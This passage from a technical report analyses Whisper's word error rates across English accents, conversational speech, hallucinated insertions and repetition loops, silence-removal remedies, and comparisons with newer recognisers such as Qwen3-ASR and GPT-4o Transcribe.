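The reference transcripts may be part of the problem. Weilinghoff notes that they include hesitations and false starts, which Whisper often omits. Newsreaders rarely hesitate, however. Weilinghoff also notes that Whisper sometimes invents repeated phrases, especially in poor audio, long silences or passages where Nigerians switch to Pidgin. Some references may also cover only part of the recording. Every word Whisper correctly transcribed outside that part would then count as an insertion, which could push the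 WER above 100%. This could also explain why some Scottish files scored badly with every size of Whisper.

The measured factors explained 65% of the variation in WER, and adding the individual file as a factor raised this to 96%. A researcher can learn more about whether Whisper will work on a particular interview by trying it on ten minutes of the recording than from the average for the speaker's country.

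### Conversations between friends

The video calls in the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus, or EdAcc, come closer to ordinary conversation. They last 20 to 60 minutes, and the speakers have 51 different first languages. Sanabria and colleagues suggested topics such as hobbies and let the participants record themselves, so that they would speak naturally. The table compares the results on these calls with those on clean audiobook recordings.

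| System | WER, EdAcc conversations | WER, audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 19.7% | 2.7% |
| Commercial system | 18.7% | 3.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 36.1% | 2.9% |

As in OpenAI's tests, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 had almost the same error rate on audiobooks but very different error rates on other speech. Whisper's error rate was seven times as high on the calls as on the audiobooks.

That sevenfold increase reflects at least three differences between the recordings. The audiobook readers are mostly American, while the callers come from all over the world. The callers are chatting rather than reading. The software also recorded both callers on one audio channel, so their voices were mixed when they spoke at once. In addition, the human transcribers wrote down hesitations and overlapping speech, so some of Whisper's errors may be omissions that most readers would welcome.

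Results also depend on which conversations are tested. Sanabria and colleagues randomly divided the calls into two sets of about 30. Whisper's WER differed by 3 points between the sets, and it beat the commercial system on one (with a WER of 16.4%) but lost to it on the other. Small differences between accents may therefore not mean much, since each accent has far fewer calls than either set.

Ayllon and colleagues measured much lower error rates on two-person conversations: 6.5% to 8.8% for the ten best systems, and a median of 9.6% across all systems tested. Newer systems are part of the reason, but the recordings were probably easier too. Each speaker had a separate channel, and the researchers cut the conversations into short segments. If a meeting tool records each participant separately, Whisper should make fewer errors than it did on the mixed audio in EdAcc.

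### Does conversation widen the accent gap?

If Whisper is less accurate on some accents and on conversation, it might be especially inaccurate when the two are combined. Whether it is depends partly on how one measures the gap between accent groups. Suppose Whisper's WER is 2% for one group and 4% for another when they read aloud. If conversation multiplies both rates by five, they become 10% and 20%. The absolute gap grows from 2 points to 10, but the ratio is still 2. If conversation instead adds 8 points to both, they become 10% and 12%, so the absolute gap stays the same and the ratio falls to 1.2. Accent and style compound in the strongest sense only if both the absolute gap and the ratio rise.

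There are good reasons to expect that accent might affect Whisper's accuracy more in spontaneous speech than in read speech. Sanabria and colleagues point out that reading aloud can mask a speaker's accent. People often speak more carefully when they read, and a prompt leaves little room for their own grammar and vocabulary. Context also helps Whisper recover from an unfamiliar pronunciation, but it helps less when the sentence is broken or hard to predict. For example, the other words make up for an unclear "salt" in "could you pass the salt", but not in "the, the, um, salt, no, the other one".

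But conversation could also narrow the ratio, because crosstalk and bad microphones cause errors for speakers of every accent. L2 speakers may stumble over unfamiliar words when reading aloud, but when they talk freely, they can choose words they know how to pronounce.

The available tests don't settle whether the accuracy gap between accents changes in conversation. Ayllon and colleagues measured accent and conversation on separate recordings. In clips from online videos, the ten best systems they tested had word error rates of 4.4% to 7.0% for native speakers and 6.6% to 13.0% for speakers of varieties such as Indian, Nigerian and Filipino English, or roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many errors. The accent test used only ten clips for each of 23 accents, and an AI model chose the initial labels before people reviewed them.

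Imai and colleagues compared General American accents with all others across their six collections and found no significant difference for any recogniser. This isn't good evidence that accent stops mattering in conversation, because they had little information about the speakers and used software to guess each person's accent from the recording. Wrong guesses would make any real difference look smaller. Whisper's estimated WER was 28 percentage points higher for the other accents, but the estimate was too uncertain to be significant. Weilinghoff's data could show whether having several speakers affects accuracy more for Nigerians than for Scots, but the final statistical model doesn't include that interaction.

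Benchmarks of read speech understate how many errors Whisper makes on conversations. They probably also understate the absolute gap in error rates between accents, since that gap would stay the same only if conversation added equally many errors for every accent. There is no comparable reason to assume that the ratio between accents' error rates is higher in conversation.

In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* introduced hidden test sets to its public ranking of speech recognisers, so that developers can't tune their models to the test recordings. Appen, a data company, supplied seven of these sets, which cover scripted and conversational speech in four regional accents. Comparing the gap between accents in scripted speech with the gap in conversational speech would be more informative than comparing audiobooks with video calls, if the recordings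 are otherwise similar.

EdAcc allows an even closer comparison. Before each call, every participant read the same 69-word passage that the Speech Accent Archive uses. Researchers could run one Whisper checkpoint on both the reading and the conversation, with each speaker as their own control. They would need to remove hesitations and restarts from both references and analyse overlapping speech separately. Because the passage is so short, they would also have to pool the results for each accent, and some accents would still have too few speakers for a firm answer. But if Jamaican speakers, for example, had 1.5 times the WER of Americans on the passage and 2.5 times in conversation, that would show that the effects of accent and style on errors compound.

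## Words that Whisper invents, and for whom

Whisper sometimes adds words that nobody said. These added words made up half of large-v3's errors on recordings of Indian-accented volunteers in Common Voice. Whisper rarely does this, but it can add hundreds of words at once, so a few recordings can change the average error rate for a whole accent.

### How the decoder carries on without the audio

Whisper's decoder picks each word based on the sound and the text so far. Clear sound rules out nearly everything except the word spoken. When the sound is faint, noisy or unlike the training data, many words fit it about equally badly, so the decoder relies mostly on the text so far and continues the sentence much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word. Each word it picks is added to that text, so an invented word influences the next one. The result reads fluently because every word fits the words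 before it.

Whisper leaves a silence blank only if its decoder produces an end marker instead of another word, and it often fails to do so. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3 on 301,317 recordings chosen to contain no speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs. The researchers attribute such phrases to the video captions in Whisper's training data. The rate depends heavily on the sounds and settings. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) measured a rate of 61.9% for large-v3 on 42 clips of near-silence and 89.9% on other sounds without speech.

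Loops arise in a similar way. Suppose the decoder has produced "the first day of" and the audio gives little guidance. "The" is a likely next word, and "first" then becomes likely because the text already contains "the first day". Each repetition makes another more likely. If the software always takes the most probable token, the cycle may continue until it reaches a length limit.

*Beyond Transcription* (2025) traced many repetition loops to the part of the decoder that looks up information in the audio. The researchers collected 102 recordings that tended to cause loops and altered different parts of the network. Changing a single attention head, one of the many small units that look up this information, reduced repetition by 78.1%.

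### Indian-accented speakers in Common Voice

Ginjala and colleagues' test of 511 Indian-accented recordings gives the clearest sign that Whisper might invent more words for some accents. The table splits the word error rate (WER) into words that Whisper added and words it got wrong or left out.

| Checkpoint | Added words | Wrong or missing words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 3.2% | 14.4% | 17.6% |
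| medium | 1.5% | 11.7% | 13.2% |
| large-v3 | 9.6% | 9.4% | 19.0% |

If the added words are not counted, large-v3 has the lowest error rate of the three models. It recognised more of what the volunteers said than medium did, but it also added over six times as many words. Its rate of added words was much lower for speakers with US accents (0.96%) and Canadian accents (0.52%).

Ginjala and colleagues sorted the 495 words that large-v3 added into three kinds. Loops made up 43%, as when a volunteer read "Boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers" and the transcript began "the 1st day of the 1st day of". Another 48% were grammatical filler, function words such as "the" and "of". Their example of filler comes from a different model, which added a harmless "the" before "carnations". The remaining 9.3% changed the content, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

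Most of the added words may come from very few recordings, perhaps only one. The 511 recordings contain 5,154 words, or about ten each, but the researchers let Whisper output up to 440 tokens per recording. Short common words usually take one token each, so a loop of "the first day of" that ran to the limit could add about 430 words, equal to 8.3% of the 5,154. Without those words, large-v3's rate of added words would be about 1.3%, slightly below medium's.

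Two other details fit this explanation. Each repetition of the loop contains two function words and two other words, which would explain why the filler and the loops are almost equal in number (236 words and 213). One huge outlier would also produce the very wide confidence interval for large-v3's WER, because resampling sometimes leaves that recording out and sometimes draws it four times. Ginjala and colleagues report totals for the group, not counts for each recording, so the explanation can't be confirmed from their figures.

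A few loops can raise WER substantially. In Zolkepli's results, a version of Whisper that other developers had fine-tuned on Malay had a WER of 60.7% on Malaysian speech, but 33.9% when the roughly 1% of clips with loops were left out. Whether a clip causes a loop also depends partly on the checkpoint. The turbo model looped on only 17.2% of clips chosen because large-v3 had looped on them. A different checkpoint, or a different 511 recordings, might therefore have produced no spike.

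The decoding settings made loops more likely to remain in the transcripts. Ginjala and colleagues always took the most probable token, whereas OpenAI's software decodes a window again if the text is too repetitive, in order to catch transcripts like the one about Boyd.

The spike also comes from a single collection of read speech and doesn't appear in the others. In Fair-Speech, large-v3 had a WER of 2.6% on people whose first language was Hindi, down from 4.0% with medium. It also did well on McGuire's four Hindi speakers. These people may have different accents from the Common Voice volunteers, but if large-v3 regularly invented text for Indian speakers, these results should show some sign of it.

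Fair-Speech does show a difference between Black and White Americans, and with about 26,000 recordings, a single loop affects the rates much less. Whisper small's rate of added words was 3.4% for Black speakers and 0.8% for White speakers. With large-v3, the rates were 1.3% and 0.6%. Not all of these words are hallucinations, since transcribing one long word as two short ones also counts as an insertion.

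### Adding silence and removing sound

In one test of deliberately damaged recordings, Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence at a random point in each Common Voice recording. When the silence lasted a quarter as long as the recording, the ratio of Whisper small's highest accent-group WER to its lowest rose from 3.2 to 15.0. The WER for African-accented speakers more than quadrupled, to about 85%, while the WER for Canadians hardly changed.

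But with two or three times as much silence, the ratio was only about 1.1 times its original value. If silence especially harmed recognition of African-accented speech, adding more shouldn't have lowered the ratio. The African group has only 51 recordings, totaling roughly 500 words, so one loop that ran to the limit could add more than 80 percentage points to its WER. The 4.64 figure may therefore be due to one unlucky recording.

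Large-v3's results with the longest silences are just as erratic. Its WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian speakers but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England. Most of that rise came from added words, which went from 0.8% to 22.1% of the words spoken. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that silence redistributes Whisper's errors among accents. A simpler explanation is that the silence interrupted a loop in the Indian group and started a few in the England group. Either way, silence makes Whisper less reliable, but the test can't show which accents it harms most.

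In another test, the researchers blanked out up to 30% of each recording in several chunks. Error rates rose sharply, but the ratios between groups' rates shrank. For example, if missing sound adds 50 percentage points to error rates of 4% and 12%, the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.15, but the second group still gets 8 more errors per hundred words, and neither group has a usable transcript.

Whisper small added 51,797 words to the Fair-Speech recordings when 30% of the sound was missing, and 86% of them were in loops. Large-v3 added 10,365, of which 35% were in loops.

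### Pauses and the *Careless Whisper* study

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made Whisper's hallucinations widely known. It compared people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, with a control group without it, but did not compare accents. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short segments of American interviews through OpenAI's paid Whisper service twice.

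Whisper's inventions often changed from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed each segment twice. They looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, and checked these by hand. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" on the first run and a different cooking instruction on the second.

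The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses hallucinations that were identical both times. They judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful because they contained violence, made-up facts about people, or false signs of authority such as links to websites. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable hallucinations on the same segments.

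Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected pauses, because on average 41% of a segment from someone with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that adjusted for other factors, segments with a larger share of silence were more likely to contain hallucinations, as were segments with more words. But pauses only weakly predict which segments contain hallucinations. Among people with aphasia, segments with hallucinations were 42.4% silent on average, compared with 40.6% for those without.

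The researchers suggest that non-native speakers could be affected too, since they also hesitate more. Their data can't test this. Their statistical model included whether English was the speaker's first language, but the estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion either way.

These rates describe the service in early 2023. When the researchers reran the 187 segments that December, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Some would have had no hallucinations by chance, but about 83% of the transcripts from the first two runs had contained them, so most of the drop must be due to changes in the service.

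### What later studies found

More recent work suggests that small inventions are common. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used *HALAS* (2026), a collection of company earnings-call transcripts in which annotators marked hallucinations. The callers came from 27 countries. The annotators found hallucinations in 23.8% of 3,611 large-v3 transcripts, but loops in only 0.5%. The 23.8% can't be compared with the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper*, because the annotators counted even a single invented "was" or "the", while Koenecke and colleagues looked for longer additions. Jasiński and colleagues don't break the rate down by accent.

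Whisper's own checks for low confidence, repetition and silence were poor at identifying hallucinated transcripts. A detector that read the decoder's internal activity did much better, so that activity contains signs of hallucination that the standard checks miss.

Speech recognisers tend to hallucinate more on recordings that are less like audiobooks, which is a reason to expect more hallucinations on unfamiliar accents. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 recognisers, including ten versions of Whisper, on audiobooks and on harder material such as court hearings, medical conversations and air traffic control. It found a strong correlation (0.91) between how much a set of recordings differed from the audiobooks and how much the hallucination rate rose. In a home recording of someone saying "ripped ocean jumper", for example,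 large-v3 wrote "Thank you." An accent can make speech less like an audiobook, but so can noise, jargon and a bad microphone, and the correlation doesn't separate their effects.

### Removing silence and changing the settings

The most effective simple remedy is to remove silence and noise before Whisper receives the audio. A voice activity detector, a small program that finds speech in a recording, can do this. Barański and colleagues tested several remedies on short Common Voice recordings to which they had added up to 30 seconds of other sounds. The table gives the results for sounds that didn't overlap the speech. Its "hallucinations" are loops and any phrases on a list of Whisper's common inventions.

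| Remedy | Recordings with hallucinations | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Skipping long silences with Whisper's own setting | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC, an older speech detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero, a newer speech detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Silero, then deleting loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

In a related test, hallucinations rose from 19.5% to 28.2% when the number of candidate transcripts searched, known as the beam size, increased from one to five.

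Barański and colleagues used only speech that Whisper already transcribed correctly, and they didn't compare accents. Removing silence should help people who pause a lot, including many second-language speakers. It is less likely to help when Whisper can't interpret the speech itself. The loop about Boyd occurred in an ordinary recording, before the researchers added any silence.

Limiting the transcript's length addresses loops more directly. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) tested Whisper small on people whose speech is impaired by weak or poorly controlled muscles. The character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, was 104% when Whisper could write up to 200 tokens for clips averaging 2.4 seconds. It fell by 26 percentage points when the researchers matched the limit to each clip's length, used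 a beam of five and stopped Whisper from repeating any three-token sequence. Similar limits would have cut the Boyd transcript short. But a ban on repetition also prevents a correct transcript when someone says "I want to, I want to go", as hesitant speakers often do.

Other settings can make Whisper invent words when it transcribes second-language speakers. McGuire gave large-v3 an initial prompt containing "um" and "uh" so that it would keep more fillers. The share it kept rose from 2.5% to 40.8%, but Whisper also inserted "and they are not going to pick the right suitcase" into one speaker's story.

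Many users don't control these settings. Companies often run Whisper on general-purpose software, and Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular choice, lacks Whisper's checks for silence, repetition and low confidence. The same checkpoint may therefore hallucinate much more often in one app than in another.

Developers can also change the model itself. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the encoder's internal activity while large-v3 was running. This cut the hallucination rate on recordings without speech from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reduced hallucinations by over 80% with no loss of accuracy.

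Zolkepli found that fine-tuning can also make Whisper miss too much real speech. A Malay version of the turbo model produced words on only 16.7% of silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 68.0% for the original. Zolkepli got better results by training large-v3 both on sounds that should produce no text and on spoken versions of phrases it often invents, such as "thank you for watching". Hallucinations on silence fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and the share of spoken phrases recovered rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. Zolkepli did not break down either result by English accent. Such a breakdown matters because a model trained to output nothing when its confidence is low could start omitting words from the speakers it already recognises least accurately.

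## Whether larger and newer models close the gap

Larger versions of Whisper make far fewer errors on both second-language (L2) and native speakers. Whether the gap between the two groups shrinks or widens depends on how one measures it.

### Larger versions of Whisper

Roll and Graham compared six versions of Whisper in the same study that linked tonal languages to higher error rates. L2 speakers' WER was 244% higher than native speakers' with the tiny model (about 3.4 times as high) and 504% higher with the medium model (about six times as high). They conclude that the relative gap widens systematically as models get better at native English.

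These percentages come from different recordings as well as different speakers. The native average for Whisper comes from two collections of people reading set texts aloud. The L2 average includes one of those collections, the Speech Accent Archive, but also recordings of learners taking speaking tests or practising on an online platform. Every version of Whisper had a high WER on these learner recordings, from 12.8% to 30.7%, and there are no comparable recordings of native speakers. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from speaking style and recording conditions.

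The mix of recordings also affects the trend. On the speaking tests, medium had a WER of 20.7%, worse than small (16.5%) and large (13.9%), which helps explain why the gap peaks at medium. Simple averages of the published rates come close to Roll and Graham's percentages for tiny and medium. They put the large model's gap at about 460%, so even on this measure it is smaller than medium's.

The Speech Accent Archive allows a fairer comparison, because both groups read the same 69-word passage.

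| Version | Native speakers (WER) | L2 speakers (WER) | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 231% |
| base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 points | 276% |
| small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 331% |
| medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 points | 360% |
| large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 367% |

From the tiny model to the large one, the absolute gap fell by more than half, but the relative gap rose from 231% to 367%. L2 speakers had about five fewer errors in the passage, and native speakers had two fewer. Because native speakers started with fewer errors, theirs fell by 75%, compared with 65% for L2 speakers. Most of the increase in the relative gap came between the tiny and small models. The difference between medium and large isn't meaningful, since rounding alone could put the large model's relative gap anywhere from 337% to 400%.

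The relative gap doesn't always widen as models get larger. In Weilinghoff's recordings, Nigerian speakers had 1.7 times the WER of Scottish speakers with the tiny model and 1.1 times with large-v3, though flawed reference transcripts may have kept the Scottish rate high. In the Svarah test, the WER of Indian speakers was 4.7 times that of native speakers with the base model and 4.5 times with large.

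Ginjala and colleagues found opposite trends in two datasets. The max/min ratio across seven ethnic groups in Fair-Speech fell from 4.0 with Whisper small to 3.1 with large-v3, while the ratio across accents in Common Voice rose from 3.2 to 5.3. The rise is due to the many extra words in large-v3's transcripts of volunteers with Indian accents.

A large model can still do badly on a particular accent. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a WER of about 38% for Whisper large on 57 Nepali speakers, compared with 2% to 3% on audiobooks. Accent is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Whisper large had a WER of 9.8% on the Nepali speakers in Svarah.

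### Which gap matters to a user

The absolute gap matters more than the relative gap to someone who corrects transcripts by hand. At the error rates in the Speech Accent Archive, an L2 speaker who dictates a 1,000-word report with the tiny model has 83 more errors to fix than a native speaker. With the large model, the difference is 33. L2 speakers have fewer errors to fix with the large model, even though its relative gap is larger.

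The relative gap matters more when each error has a fixed consequence. Suppose an automated phone line transfers callers to a human whenever it mishears a one-word answer. At the same error rates, it would transfer L2 callers 3.3 times as often as native callers with tiny, and 4.7 times as often with large. The relative gap also shows how the remaining errors are divided between the two groups. If native and L2 speakers use a service equally, L2 speakers' share of all errors rises from 77% with tiny to 82% with large.

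But a model can have a small relative gap just because it does poorly on native speakers. Roll and Graham tested two versions of NVIDIA's Canary-1B that both had a WER of 4.0% on L2 speakers in the archive. The standard version had a WER of 0.8% on native speakers, a relative gap of 400%. The faster "Flash" version had a smaller gap, 74%, only because its WER on native speakers was higher, at 2.3%.

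The relative gap between native and L2 speakers widens with model size when measured by errors, but narrows when measured by the words Whisper gets right. The tiny model got about 9% more words right for native speakers than for L2 speakers, and the large model got about 3% more. Counting errors is still reasonable, because errors are what users notice. Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing each group's error rate alongside any measure of disparity, which lets readers calculate whichever gap they need.

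### Systems released from 2021 to 2025

Metzger and colleagues compared 16 systems by release date rather than size. The systems came out between 2021 and 2025 and include three versions of Whisper. On each of eight sets of recordings, they measured the absolute gap in WER between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average WER. The standard was mainstream American English, except in the British Isles collection, where it was southern English.

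The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers in the British Isles collection, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap fell significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, the British Isles collection and the read sentences of L2-ARCTIC. In the British Isles collection, it then widened with the most recent releases, returning to its average for the whole period. In L2-ARCTIC, even the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points.

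The other six sets are weaker evidence of stagnation than they seem. With only 16 systems, the correlation between release order and the gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline in the gap. Release order is also only a rough guide to progress, because the systems come from eight organisations with different aims. For example, Meta built its MMS model to cover more than 1,000 languages, not to be the best at English.

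Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks, using what they call mean degradation:

Mean degradation = the average of (later WER − earlier WER), over all pairs of systems in which the later one has the higher WER

Suppose three successive systems have WERs of 2%, 1% and 1.5% for American speakers. The later system is worse in only one pair, the second and third, so mean degradation is that pair's difference, 0.5 points. The table gives the real results.

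| Recordings | Worst-served accent | Its mean degradation | Standard accent's mean degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read sentences | Vietnamese | 11.3 points | 3.9 points |
| L2-ARCTIC, unscripted stories | Korean | 9.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 points | 11.6 points |
| British Isles collection | Irish | 16.5 points | 8.3 points |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
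| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 points | 1.3 points |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 12.2 points | 2.3 points |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.4 points | 2.6 points |

The accent Whisper transcribes least accurately had larger setbacks than the standard accent in every set, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the Speech Accent Archive and the British Isles collection. For the unscripted stories, however, the only recording in the standard accent is by one of the researchers.

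Mean degradation partly reflects how many errors a group had all along, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that new systems are disproportionately worse for these speakers. If Vietnamese speakers had three times the American WER with each of the three imaginary systems, their rates would be 6%, 3% and 4.5%. Errors would rise by half for both groups at the last step, but mean degradation would be 1.5 points for Vietnamese speakers and 0.5 for Americans.

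Meta's MMS, from May 2023, did 65 points worse than Whisper large-v2, from December 2022, on speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, reading the hearing-test sentences. This was the biggest setback from an older model to a newer one. No Whisper update caused a drop that large, but a developer who switched to MMS because it was newer would have made the service useless for these speakers. ALLSSTAR averages about five speakers per L2 background, so the figure may describe very few people.

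Whisper does well in several of these comparisons. NVIDIA's Canary, from July 2025, has an error rate of about 5% on a popular public leaderboard. But on Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince*, its word error rate was 10 percentage points higher than Whisper large-v2's. Canary wrote "turn me a say" for "draw me a sheep", which large-v2 transcribed correctly.

The original Whisper large model did badly on Americans in the Speech Accent Archive, which is why the two setbacks there are almost equal. Their accent is unlikely to be the reason, since Whisper large had a WER of 0.9% on Roll and Graham's native speakers reading the same passage. Metzger and colleagues cut the readings into clips of 50 speech sounds each, and Whisper may have transcribed these short clips poorly.

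### From large-v2 to large-v3

A newer version of Whisper isn't better for every accent either. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) tested 12 recognisers on role-played customer service calls in 14 accents, with 10 to 16 speakers per accent. Nobody had published the recordings before, so the models can't have trained on them. The table gives the WER for two Whisper models and for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the newer model from Alibaba.

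| Accent | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 9.3% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| General American | 11.0% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Indian | 33.0% | 11.9% | 10.3% |
| Southern American | 13.7% | 12.1% | 6.4% |
| Irish | 12.8% | 13.0% | 6.6% |
| Canadian | 16.4% | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| African American | 14.6% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| British | 14.2% | 16.6% | 9.2% |
| Welsh | 16.6% | 16.6% | 9.5% |
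| Scottish | 17.4% | 17.3% | 11.1% |
| Singaporean | 15.9% | 18.0% | 10.9% |
| Mexican | 14.3% | 18.4% | 9.3% |
| South African | 16.2% | 19.1% | 8.9% |
| Chinese | 18.2% | 20.1% | 10.3% |

Large-v3 had a lower WER than large-v2 on six accents and a higher one on seven. The average fell by only one point, entirely because the WER for Indian speakers dropped from 33.0% to 11.9%. In Common Voice, by contrast, large-v3 was the model that failed on Indian speakers. A checkpoint's sudden failure on an accent in one collection is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform on that accent elsewhere.

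Some of Whisper's errors come from the way software divides long calls into pieces. Large-v3's average WER was 10.7% when people marked the boundaries, 15.0% with the Silero speech detector and 42.9% when the software cut every 30 seconds. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B stayed between 7.8% and 8.3% under the same conditions. The table uses Silero, so part of the variation between accents may come from where Silero cut the calls.

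### Recognisers built on language models

Like Qwen3-ASR, several other recent recognisers use a large language model as their decoder. Such models learn mostly from standard English text, so they might "correct" other varieties more often. Ginjala and colleagues compared several of these systems with Whisper on Common Voice.

| Model | Best-served accent | Worst-served accent | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
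| Whisper large-v3 | Canada, 3.6% | Indian, 19.0% | 5.34 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | Canada, 4.3% | African, 16.1% | 3.74 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | Canada, 3.1% | Indian, 10.4% | 3.30 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Australia, 4.0% | African, 8.0% | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Australia, 4.4% | African, 8.0% | 1.82 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B improves on Whisper for the speakers whom Whisper serves worst. Its WER for Indian speakers was 7.8%, while large-v3's was 9.4% even without counting the words it added. But comparing Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's ratio of 1.82 with large-v3's 5.34 exaggerates the progress. Without the added words, large-v3's worst-served group would be African speakers, and its ratio would be about 3.6. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's ratio is also slightly lower because it did worse on Canadians, with a WER of 4.6% against large-v3's 3.6%.

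The ratio is also unstable. Moderate background noise raised it from 1.82 to 2.96 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian speakers but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadians. Noise doesn't make speech easier to recognize, so the drop is probably due to the small Canadian sample.

IBM's two Granite models show that a language model doesn't guarantee even results, and the larger model's results were less even than the smaller's. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to Granite compressing the audio into a short summary before the language model receives it, which may discard details of pronunciation. Qwen3-ASR passes on more of the sound. The explanation is plausible, but the systems also differ in their training data, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of the design.

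Common Voice may also overstate the accuracy of language models, because their training data may include its Wikipedia sentences. The call-centre recordings avoid this problem, and on them Qwen3-ASR is only slightly more even across accents than Whisper. The max/min ratio was 2.4 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and 2.5 for Whisper large-v3, although the absolute gap was 6.4 points for Qwen3-ASR and 12.0 for Whisper. Across the ten systems other than Whisper, the ratio ranged from about 2.3 to 3.0. The best of the new models make roughly half as many errors as Whisper on nearly every accent, but they still make more than twice as many errors for their worst-served speakers as for their best-served ones.

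### Synthesised accents

In one test, the newest models seem to have nearly closed the gap. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, used voice cloning to produce the same questions in six English accents, with two voices for each. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that accepts speech, had WERs between 5.8% and 8.4%, and OmniVinci, a similar model, between 5.8% and 9.1%. The researchers wanted to compare the models' answers and checked the transcripts mainly to rule out recognition errors as a cause of any differences.

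Whisper small was even more consistent, with WERs between 10.8% and 11.5%. But on real recordings in Common Voice, the same model made over three times as many errors on the accent it recognised worst as on the one it recognised best. The cloned voices were probably easier to recognise than real accented speech, so the test can't show that newer models have narrowed the gap between accents.

Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in children's voices. In *Back to Basics*, they tested Whisper large-v3 on real recordings of children and on synthetic versions of the same sentences. The WER was 21.7% on the real recordings and 3.7% on the synthetic ones, which lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real speech.

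### The newest commercial models

OpenAI's *Introducing our next generation audio models* presents gpt-4o-transcribe, a paid successor to Whisper, as more reliable on accented speech. Outside tests have had mixed results. Tay and colleagues measured a word error rate of 2.6% for gpt-4o-transcribe and 4.1% for Whisper large-v3 on 1,000 short English clips from people with non-native accents. The best system they tested, ElevenLabs' Scribe V1, had a rate of 2.2%.

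Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba found the reverse on their own recordings of dialogue in 16 English accents. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* gives average WERs of 28.6% for GPT-4o Transcribe, 21.3% for Whisper large-v3 and 16.1% for Alibaba's own Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Accent may not be the reason for GPT-4o Transcribe's high error rate. In the same report, its WER was only 1.4% on clean audiobooks but 25.5% on GigaSpeech, a general collection of English recordings, where Whisper's was 9.8%. GPT-4o Transcribe also did far worse than Whisper on the African parliamentary debates in AfriSpeech-MultiBench. Both tests of accented speech average all the accents together, so neither shows how large the gap between accents is.

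The companies' figures for their latest models have the same limitation:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-Transcribe, the successor to GPT-4o Transcribe, has a WER of 3.31% on a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs*. That is 0.7 points better than the older model.
- **Google:** Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* gives an average WER of 5.04% for recorded audio on FLEURS, a collection of read sentences in many languages. The company's developer guide, *Audio transcription*, adds that the model "handles diverse accents".
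- **Microsoft:** Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), an announcement from December, reports an average of 4.5% across 64 languages on FLEURS, ahead of its rivals from Google and OpenAI.

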